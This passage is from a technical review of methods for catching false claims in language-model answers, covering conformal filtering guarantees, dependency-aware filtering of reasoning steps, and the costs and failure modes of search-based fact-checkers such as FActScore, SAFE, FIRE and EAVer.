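At α = 0.2, the filter removes the false claim and keeps both true ones. At α = 0.05, the formula requires a tenth threshold, but there are only nine, so the filter has to remove everything. To avoid this, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which means 19 labeled answers for a 5% error rate and 99 for 1%.

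### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the labeled answers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is true if all the questions are drawn at random from the same pool and processed with the same model, claim splitter and scoring method.

The new answer also has a safe threshold, although it is unknown. By exchangeability, this threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 when grouped with the original nine, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. If it is, at most seven of the original thresholds are below it, so it cannot be higher than the eighth, which is the cutoff of 0.70. A cutoff at or above an answer's safe threshold removes all of its false claims. The filtered answer therefore has at least an 80% chance of being free of errors, and nobody has to label it.

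With n labeled answers, the same argument gives a probability of at least

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

If no two safe thresholds are equal, the first expression is the exact probability, and it exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1). In that case, the filter is only slightly stricter than necessary when n is large.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the confidence score. Random scores would give the same guarantee, but many false claims would then score high, which would raise the cutoff and remove a large share of the true claims.

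### An average over whole answers

The guarantee applies to whole filtered answers. At α = 0.2, about 80 of 100 filtered answers should contain no false claim, and the other 20 may each contain one or more. This is much stricter than requiring 80% of the claims to be true. An answer whose claims have all been removed counts as free of errors.

The 80% is also an average over questions. A filter could be right 95% of the time on geography and 65% of the time on little-known people and still meet its target if the two kinds of question were equally common.

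Finally, the 80% is an average over all the sets of labeled answers that the developer might have collected, and the true rate for the one set they have may be higher or lower. With nine labeled answers, the true rate has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, assuming no ties. With 1,000, the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points. Mohri and Hashimoto measured a standard deviation of about 9 points when they calibrated on 25 answers and tested on 25 others.

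Confident errors can cause this method to remove many true claims, because a single one is enough to set an answer's safe threshold. If more than 20% of answers contain a false claim with a confidence of 0.99, a filter with α = 0.2 needs a cutoff of about 0.99 or higher, and few true claims will score high enough to be kept.

A developer who finds this guarantee too strict can require only a certain share of the kept claims to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto tried this, using shares such as 70% for biographies. The proof is nearly the same, but they found that the gains were small.

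Another option is to limit the average share of kept claims that are false. This is harder to guarantee, because a stricter filter can raise that share. If one of four claims is false, the share is 25%, and removing a true claim raises it to 33%. Standard methods assume that the error never increases as the filter gets stricter. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) drops this assumption, and its proof instead requires that small changes in the setting or the calibration data have only limited effects. The method starts from the strictest setting and loosens it only as long as every setting along the way meets the limit, with a small safety margin. On medical questions, it kept more of the true claims than existing methods and came closer to the chosen error rate.

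### First results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their filter on 50 biographies, 50 answers to Google search queries from Natural Questions, and 50 solutions to math problems. GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims, and merged the claims that the filter kept into new text. The researchers labeled all the claims by hand. The best confidence score was the number of times a claim appeared in five other sampled answers.

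Only about a quarter of the original biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On the search queries, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by roughly 15 points. The math solutions improved by about as much with only 10% of the steps removed.

The filtered biographies were much less detailed. The biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a Romanian activist, was reduced to his nationality, occupation, and years of birth and death. Filtering removed every claim from another biography, about a Colombian high jumper, and the system recommended a search engine instead.

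The merging step is a weak point because the guarantee covers the kept claims but not the merged text. If GPT-4 added a detail while merging the claims, the filter would not have checked it. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of claims next to the merged text.

### Adapting to the question

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that a single cutoff for removing claims from biographies by GPT-3.5 Turbo let through more errors about people whose Wikipedia pages had few views.

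Their method makes the cutoff a function of the question's features, such as its topic. It fits this function by quantile regression, which penalizes each labeled answer for the gap between its safe threshold S and the proposed cutoff g:

- (1 − α)(S − g) if the cutoff is too low
- α(g − S) if the cutoff is too high.

At α = 0.2, a cutoff that is too low is penalized four times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Within a group of questions, the total penalty is smallest when about 80% of the safe thresholds are at or below the cutoff. The fit also includes the new question, with trial values in place of its unknown safe threshold. With a small random adjustment to the cutoff, the chance of an error-free answer is 1 − α in every group the developer specified in advance. No method can guarantee this for every individual question without strong assumptions about the data.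 On the biographies, the method kept fewer claims about obscure people and more about famous ones.

Cherian and colleagues also let α vary. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often a shingles vaccine is required, requiring a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while requiring 63% kept almost all of it. Their method uses one part of the labeled data to learn which level would keep at least 70% of the claims, and the other part to calibrate the stated probability. In tests on medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated. A reader might still reject medical advice with a 37% chance of containing an error, but would know the risk.

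A better confidence score is the other way to keep more claims. On the same medical questions, the usual method of scoring each claim by its number of supporting samples kept 24% of the claims at a 90% guarantee. A weighted combination of four scores, with weights tuned to keep as many claims as possible, kept 39%. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the claims by comparing them with a reference answer, so these results depend on the accuracy of those labels.

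*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) adapts the cutoff without predefined groups. A small neural network takes a numerical representation of the question and estimates τ, the highest risk score the filter can usually allow on such a question. The method divides each claim's risk score by τ and compares the result with a single cutoff. Suppose that cutoff is 1 and the Curie claims have risk scores of 0.03, 0.10 and 0.45. With τ = 0.20, the filter keeps the first two. If the question resembled ones on which the model makes confident errors, τ might be 0.05, and the filter would keep only the first.

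The network learns from one set of labeled answers, and a second set determines the cutoff. The new answer is therefore exchangeable with the second set, and the overall guarantee holds even if the estimates of τ are poor. Poor estimates only make the filter perform less evenly across topics.

The researchers scored claims by claim-conditioned probability because it detected false claims best on all three models they tested. The table shows the percentage of filtered answers from one of these models, Gemma 3 12B, that were free of errors, against a target of 80%.

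| Category | One cutoff for all questions | Cutoff adapted to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1 | 81.2 |
| Events | 74.0 | 77.7 |
| Biographies | 75.4 | 79.8 |
| Landmarks | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Books | 86.1 | 81.0 |
| Inventions | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| Cities | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Movies | 87.7 | 80.0 |

The average distance from the target fell from 6.5 points to 0.9. Using a separate cutoff for each category reduced it to 0.5 points, but required knowing the category of each new question. The adapted cutoffs varied more with the choice of labeled answers.

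The filter removed about 80% of the true claims with or without an adaptive cutoff, leaving fewer than five claims per answer. Mohri and Hashimoto kept about half of all claims at the same target, but they used a stronger model and a score based on repeated sampling, either of which could explain the difference.

### Steps that depend on each other

Removing one claim from a biography usually doesn't affect the others, but removing a step from a mathematical argument may leave a later step without support. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that √2 is irrational, in which the step "p² is even" is justified only if the earlier step "p² = 2q²" remains.

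Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, show that the original filter can remove a step that later steps depend on. In one problem, GPT-4 calculated the slope of a line in two ways and then set the results equal. The filter removed the second calculation but kept the step beginning "Setting these equal", so a reader could not tell what "these" referred to. They therefore require each remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it.

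Their method first has GPT-4o draw a graph of which steps depend on which. For each possible risk threshold, a program keeps the steps whose risk is at or below it, then deletes any step that depends on a missing one. An answer's safe threshold is now the risk level at which the first faulty set of steps appears. The rest of the calibration works as before. The guarantee holds even if the graphs are wrong, as long as people label the resulting sets of steps directly, but a poor graph can make the filter stricter than necessary.

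On competition math problems, about 90% of the filtered solutions met this stricter standard, and filtering kept close to 80% of the steps. Using the graph usually preserved more steps than assuming that each step depends on all earlier ones. Deleting unsupported steps only after ordinary filtering also worked, but it often removed more steps than the developer's target required.

The remaining steps can also help the model do better on a second attempt. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the original problem and a filtered solution to complete, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% at α = 0.05. With solutions from the original filter, which could have gaps in the argument, it fell only to 26%.

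GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions, which limits the method for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. The graphs for biographies made no sense and contained circular dependencies. The original filter seems adequate for biographies, since most facts about a person do not follow from one another.

### Several rounds of retrieval

Conformal filtering can also use evidence from outside the model. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applies it to a system that searches for documents up to three times, using what it has found to write the next query. For each document, the method multiplies the document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. The highest product is the claim's confidence score, which does not involve token probabilities.

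The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets. Before filtering, the evidence supported every claim in 56% to 76% of the answers, depending on the model and dataset. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 96% and 97%. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of the answers still contained any.

The results for GPT-4o mini show how much of this improvement came from empty answers. "Fully supported" here refers only to answers with at least one claim left. All figures are percentages.

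| Dataset | Answers left, 80% target | Fully supported, 80% target | Answers left, 95% target | Fully supported, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.8 | 76.9 | 10.8 | 78.5 |
| Natural Questions | 64.6 | 70.3 | 9.7 | 71.7 |
| TriviaQA | 92.6 | 80.7 | 48.4 | 95.1 |

On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the stricter target removed every claim from most answers and left the remaining answers barely more reliable. Under the "95%" setting, about 28% of the non-empty Natural Questions answers contained an unsupported claim. The guarantee still holds because it counts empty answers as successes.

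The confidence score is probably part of the problem because it relies on similarity, and a document about Curie's second Nobel Prize is almost as similar to a claim with the year 1910 as to one with 1911. The small number of labeled answers also matters. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 at a time, and at a 95% target the formula then selects the highest of the 30 safe thresholds, so a single answer with a high-scoring error could determine the cutoff for every question.

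### Empty answers, changed data and planted errors

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of conformal filtering so far, covering biographies, math problems and Natural Questions. The answering model received a reference text for each question, such as the person's Wikipedia page for a biography, so that failed searches wouldn't affect the results. GPT-5 nano split the answers into claims, labeled them and merged those that remained after filtering.

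They argue that the usual measure, the share of filtered answers without a false claim, rewards a system for deleting everything. They therefore add several others:

- the share of answers with at least one claim left
- the share of those answers that contain no false claim
- the share of all answers with enough correct information to answer the question
- the same share among answers that had enough information before filtering.

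The last measure separates damage done by the filter from weaknesses in the original answer, since a filter cannot add missing facts.

At strict targets, many answers became empty, and every confidence score tested lost a large share of the true claims. When a language model scored the claims, numbers worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, and averaging five replies consistently improved results. Giving the scoring model the reference text also preserved more true claims. Chain of thought, instructions to highlight evidence, and larger scoring models had no reliable benefit. Within the Qwen3 family, the version with 0.6 billion parameters preserved useful answers about as well as the one with 32 billion.

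The guarantee also failed when the labeled answers did not match the new ones. Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter for small open models with either 50 examples from the same model or the 50 that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially at strict settings, and the drop was largest on math problems. Some entailment-based scores still met the target with Qwen3 4B, but they removed many more true claims and were less dependable with other models. Chen and colleagues warn that changing how users phrase questions or how answers are split into claims could also break the guarantee.

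In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote these distractors, and the researchers kept only those that a model classified as something it might have written. The share of error-free answers fell sharply as the number of distractors grew. This is consistent with the proof, which requires the labeled and new answers to be exchangeable. They no longer were, because the labeled answers contained no distractors. But the result shows that the confidence scores did not separate convincing falsehoods from true claims well enough to make up for the mismatch.

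Adding distractors to the labeled calibration answers restored the guarantee only if there were enough of them. When 25% of the claims in the test answers were distractors, 10% in the calibration answers was too few, while 25% or more brought the results back up to the target. But this also made the cutoff much higher, which left many more answers empty. In practice, a developer would not know the right percentage, and would let through too many errors if they guessed too low or remove more claims than necessary if they guessed too high.

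### Using a smaller model to score claims

Chen and colleagues also compared language models' stated confidence with scores from much smaller entailment models. One of these scores, which measured how strongly the whole reference text implied a claim, matched or beat the language models' confidence on biographies in all the settings they compared. A filter may therefore benefit more from a model trained for this one task than from a large one.

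The researchers put the reduction in computation at more than 100-fold, but their own estimates for a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply show a smaller difference for the models they tested. The entailment model DeBERTa needs about 4.9 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b needs 29 times as many, and Qwen3 8B needs 67 times as many. Only DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that they list for comparison, needs more than 100 times as many, at about 300 times. Averaging five replies per claim, as the researchers did with their better prompts, would widen all these gaps.

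The entailment model was given the reference text, so this result does not show that it could replace a language model's assessment of its own recalled claims. To check the Curie sentence, the entailment model would need a passage that gives the year of the second prize. Without one, it could only compare the claim with the language model's other answers, which might repeat the error.

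## Comparison with external fact-checking

To check whether Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1910 or 1911, for example, an external fact-checker looks for a text that gives the year. It can catch errors even when the model is fully confident, but only if it finds the right text and interprets it correctly.

### Query, evidence, verdict

The checker turns a single claim into a search query, retrieves a few passages and has a language model decide whether they support the claim. When Min and colleagues' FActScore system checks a biography, it searches only the Wikipedia article about that person. It retrieves five passages of up to 256 tokens each and puts them in a prompt with the claim and the question "True or False?" The verdict is the more probable of the two words, so the method is much like P(True) with evidence added.

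The evidence does not always override what the model learned in training. Because of his name, the models accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even though a passage described him as a Canadian architect. Min and colleagues therefore tried a second test, which hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates its probability with a model that fills gaps by looking up text. The claim fails if the average probability is below 0.3. This test rejected the claim about Oboh.

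SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. A language model first rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own and checks whether it is relevant to the question. It then issues up to five search queries, one after another, and judges the claim from the results. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 13 calls per claim, five of them to the search engine. In its tests, SAFE ran an average of 107 searches per answer.

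Newer checkers search less. *FIRE* (2024), for example, lets the model choose at each step whether to give a verdict or search again. The table shows the cost of checking 559 claims with GPT-4o mini.

| Checker | Model cost | Search cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.25 |
| FIRE | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.25 |
| FIRE without search | $0.11 | none | 1.34 |

SAFE cost about 0.6 cents per claim and FIRE about 0.06 cents. Human fact-checkers cost far more. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, or roughly 11 cents per fact, to have annotators check the facts against Wikipedia. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, paid about $7.50 per claim to have three professionals compare it with web pages.

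In the FActScore tests, the best automatic version for each model estimated the share of supported facts to within 2 percentage points of the human figure. But wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts cancel out in this estimate, so its accuracy is weak evidence that individual facts were judged correctly. Two human annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which model wrote them.

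### The same claims with and without evidence

Min and colleagues also had models judge the same facts without passages. The table shows F1 scores, in percent, for finding unsupported facts in biographies written by three systems, including Perplexity AI, which searches the web before writing.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no passages | 40.0 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
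| ChatGPT, with passages | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| LLaMA 7B, no passages | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| LLaMA 7B, with passages | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| Flagging every fact | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |

Without retrieved Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT did worse than a rule that flags every fact as unsupported. It accepted 82% of InstructGPT's facts without the passages and 48% with them, while Wikipedia supported only 42.5%. The comparison somewhat favors retrieval because the annotators also used Wikipedia, and a model without the article can't identify which true facts the article omits.

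These models date from 2023, and later comparisons are much closer. *FIRE* reports the F1 score for false claims with GPT-4o on three sets of labeled claims:

| Checker | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| FIRE | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| FIRE without search | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Search helped clearly on the first set only. On BingCheck, GPT-4o found false claims best from memory.

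*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison for gray-box detection because it includes token-probability scores. The researchers tested three small open models on nine datasets of claims written by people, templates and other models. The table shows average AUROC in percent. For the last row, the model received five Google search snippets per claim.

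| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 70.9 | 69.0 | 66.4 |
| Perplexity | 68.6 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 69.8 | 67.1 | 48.6 |
| Verbalized confidence | 74.7 | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| INTRA, a probe | 77.7 | 72.8 | 69.5 |
| Verbalized confidence with search | 77.7 | 78.2 | 76.5 |

Verbalized confidence scored 3 to 7 points higher with search than without it, and sequence probability scored 7 to 10 points below the version with search. Token probabilities were at a disadvantage because the models read finished claims, many from other sources, so the probabilities do not show what else a model might have written while generating a claim. INTRA, which Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on middle-layer activations, matched verbalized confidence with search for Llama but not for the other two models.

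Without search, GPT-4.1 reached 84.0% on the same claims, higher than any of the small models reached with search. A developer who can't use a search engine may therefore gain more from using a judge model with more knowledge than from improving the scoring method.

Zheng and colleagues compared newer models with complete fact-checking systems. For their own system, EAVer, they trained a small model to run the whole process. The model lists the claims in an answer, groups those about the same subject and rates its confidence in each. If it has high confidence in every claim in a group, it judges the group from memory. Otherwise it searches and keeps a short note of the results to use for other claims in the same answer.

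The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The number of searches is an average over this benchmark and a second one.

| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | none | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 72.2 | 42.1% |
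| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer with Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

SAFE, FActScore and FIRE used GPT-4.1 in this comparison, but none of them beat GPT-4.1 alone on macro-F1. FActScore and FIRE did accept fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 alone, which matters more than macro-F1 for a product that must not let errors through. EAVer's result shows how much search can improve a small model, since Qwen3 8B without search accepted nine out of ten unsupported claims.

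Each system split the answers into claims itself, and only claims that resembled a reference claim counted, so the systems judged slightly different sets of claims. The claims produced by FActScore and FIRE matched the references poorly, so part of the reason for their lower scores may be how they split the text rather than how they checked it.

Niwa and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same 1,738 claims, taken from answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. The models had to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. GPT-5.1's macro-F1 was 0.55 from memory, 0.77 with the passage that the annotators had quoted, and 0.70 with excerpts from up to ten web pages. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 0.60, 0.75 and 0.71. Evidence still appears to help good models on topics where false information circulates. Part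 of the gain is an artifact, because about a third of the claims are labeled "not enough information", and that label depends on what the annotators happened to find.

### How external checkers fail

Finding the evidence is usually harder than judging it. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes ChatGPT made when checking claims against retrieved passages. In 70% of them, the passages contained no direct evidence, often because checking the claim required reading a whole article. For example, no single passage shows that an actor did not appear in a film. Irrelevant passages caused another 17% of the mistakes, and in 7% the claim was missing its original context. ChatGPT misread the right passage in only one case.

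*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compared a checker's accuracy when it searched for evidence with its accuracy when given the correct evidence. On 63 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, the checker was right 38% of the time with a single search, 48% when it could search again, and 87% when given the correct evidence. On 55 climate claims, the figures were 60%, 56% and 71%. The samples are small, and the drop from 60% to 56% is a difference of two claims, but the advantage of correct evidence on AVeriTeC is far too large to be due to chance.

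In medicine, the right evidence may not exist in any one document. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 passages from a collection of 30 million, drawn from research papers and medical reference works. It refuted only 17% of the errors that clinicians marked in long answers to patients' questions. In a subset that five clinicians double-checked, it found 26% of the errors, and 56% of its refutations were correct. Larger models, more reasoning and authoritative websites did not solve the problem. Mistral Small 3, an older model with 24 billion parameters, found 35% of the errors in this subset.

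External fact-checking can be difficult because a claim and its evidence may describe the same fact in different terms. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, checked against a source that gives the dose per kilogram of body weight. Zheng and colleagues give a similar example with dates, in which a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages with both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, the year he received it.

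A source can also be out of date, or more recent than the answer it is used to judge. In the Japanese benchmark, the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. Niwa and colleagues therefore recorded the date on which each label was valid. Telling the models this date significantly changed the scores of three of the six and had no clear effect on the others, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.

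Adding context to a claim can make a model accept it too readily. The four smaller models in that study accepted far more claims when they also saw the question and the full answer. LLM-jp-4 labeled 93% of the claims as supported, up from 54%, even with the decisive passage in the prompt. It seems to have treated the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim. The two commercial models were much less affected, but with a small model it is safer to put the missing context into the claim itself.

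Self-based scores miss misconceptions and other confident errors, which a good source can expose, and they work worst on subjects where the model has little information. Search does not fully solve the second problem. Min and colleagues found that even for Perplexity AI, which searches the web, the share of supported facts was about half as high for the least-known people as for the best known, probably in part because less has been written about them.

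### When the checker supplies the labels

Many results for self-based detectors, including the main English tests of claim-conditioned probability, rely on labels from external checkers. These tests therefore count a detector as correct when it agrees with the checker, even if the checker is wrong.

Min and colleagues took 30 claims by ChatGPT about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, searched the whole web for them, and found that three were true. With labels based on Wikipedia, a detector that gives high confidence to one of these true claims is marked wrong. Conversely, if Wikipedia repeats a misconception that the model has learned, the model's claim is labeled true, and a detector that gives it high confidence is marked right.

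These labels also make it hard to compare self-based detection with external checking, because a checker that uses the same source as the labels has an advantage. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, VeriFastScore beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 5 points of macro-F1 on VeriFastScore's own benchmark but trailed it by 7 points on the human-labeled FaStFact-Bench. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but a lead that appears only on labels related to the checker is not reliable evidence that the checker is better.

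Human labels are better but not perfect. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a model with checking tools compared pairs of long factual answers and agreed with the reference labels more often than human annotators did. Agreement also depended heavily on the prompt, as GPT-4o without tools scored 63% with one standard prompt and 78% with another.

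### Delay, privacy and recent events

A search adds between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds per claim, according to Vazhentsev and colleagues. Their probe took about one-twentieth of the computing time of verbalized confidence with search. But generating the written reasoning can take longer than the search. In the cost table above, FIRE needed about 8 seconds per claim with or without search, while SAFE needed 27. SAFE would take about 16 minutes to check a biography with 35 claims if it checked them one at a time.

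Searching the web also sends the content of the claims to another company. A query about a patient's diagnosis or an unreleased product could reveal confidential information, even if the language model runs on the developer's own computers. A local copy of Wikipedia avoids this, but it becomes outdated. FActScore's copy dates from April 1, 2023, so it can't confirm anything that happened later.

Self-based detectors are also limited by the date of the model's training data. If a company has changed its chief executive since then, the model may name the previous one with a probability close to 1, and asking it again will not reveal the error. Of these methods, only live search can work reliably for recent events.

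### Searching only when the model is unsure

A hybrid system uses a cheap score to decide which claims to check. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, built one that works while the model is still writing. After each sentence, it goes through these steps:

1. The model lists the key concepts in the sentence, such as names, places and dates.
2. The program scores each concept by its lowest token probability.
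3. For each uncertain concept, starting with the least probable, the model writes a yes-or-no question and answers it using web search results.
4. If an answer contradicts the sentence, the model corrects the sentence before it writes the next one.

In the Curie sentence, the concepts should include "1910" but not "won", so harmless uncertainty about the verb would not trigger a search. Taking the minimum also keeps an easily predicted surname from masking a low probability for the first name.

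Varshney and colleagues tested the system on articles GPT-3.5 wrote about 150 topics. It detected about 88% of the hallucinations and corrected 57.6% of those. The hallucination rate fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. Corrections alone would have lowered it only to about 23%, so much of the improvement probably came from preventing later errors that build on earlier ones. When the system wrongly flagged true sentences, the correction step did not introduce new errors into them.

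They also tried having the model answer the questions from memory, but preferred web search because the model's knowledge may be out of date and is hard to extract reliably. If a model returns no token probabilities, as with most of the newest closed models, they suggest checking every concept or choosing some by a simple rule.

*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model instead of a search engine. The first model answers the question ten times, and an entailment model measures how much the answers disagree. The system accepts the answer if the disagreement is below one threshold and flags it if the disagreement is above a higher one. If the disagreement falls between the thresholds, the second model also answers ten times, and the decision depends on how well its answers match those of the first.

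Consulting the second model on every question raised the AUROC by 7 to 10 points when that model was Llama 3 70B. To keep 95% of this gain, the system still had to consult it on 72% to 86.5% of the questions, depending on the dataset. Keeping 70% of the gain required consulting it on 40% to 49% of the questions. The system never consults the second model if the first answers 1910 all ten times, so it can miss errors that the first model repeats.

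A small calculation shows why the savings are so modest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false and an external checker catches 80% of the false claims it receives. The cheap score has an AUROC of about 77%, and its threshold determines how many claims it passes on. (These figures are invented, but the AUROC is typical of the detectors above.)

| Recall of the cheap score | True claims passed on | Claims checked | Searches saved | False claims caught |
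|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 185 | 82% | 40 |
| 80% | 42% | 458 | 54% | 64 |
| 95% | 73% | 752 | 25% | 76 |
| No cheap score | 100% | 1,000 | 0% | 80 |

The system's recall is the score's recall multiplied by the checker's, so if the score flags half of the errors, the system can catch only half of what the checker would catch by checking every claim. Raising the score's recall from 80% to 95% catches 12 more errors but requires 294 more checks, because the remaining errors have scores similar to those of true claims.

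The score must also cost less than the searches it avoids. In the *FIRE* tests, judging all 559 claims from memory cost $0.11, and checking them with search cost $0.34. Using the memory judgments to select claims for search would cost about $0.27 at 80% recall. At 95% recall it would cost about $0.37, which is more than searching for every claim. If SAFE did the checking, at $3.36 for all the claims, the same selection would save about half at 80% recall. Token probabilities add almost no cost, so they are the best first choice where an API provides them. For short answers, the first-token confidence of Gabriel and Wang would be enough to select the claims.

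EAVer shows that a model can learn to decide fairly well when to search. On FaStFact-Bench, removing the confidence rule raised the number of searches per answer from 4.1 to 7.7 and lowered macro-F1 from 74.1 to 72.2. But on the other benchmark, 15% of its verdicts on high-confidence claims were wrong, and it had judged many of those claims without a search.

A developer can find such errors only by checking some of the claims that the score doesn't flag for checking. In the example with 80% recall, there are 542 of these claims, and 20 are false. Checking a random 100 of them would find about four errors, enough to show that the score misses some but too few to measure its recall precisely.
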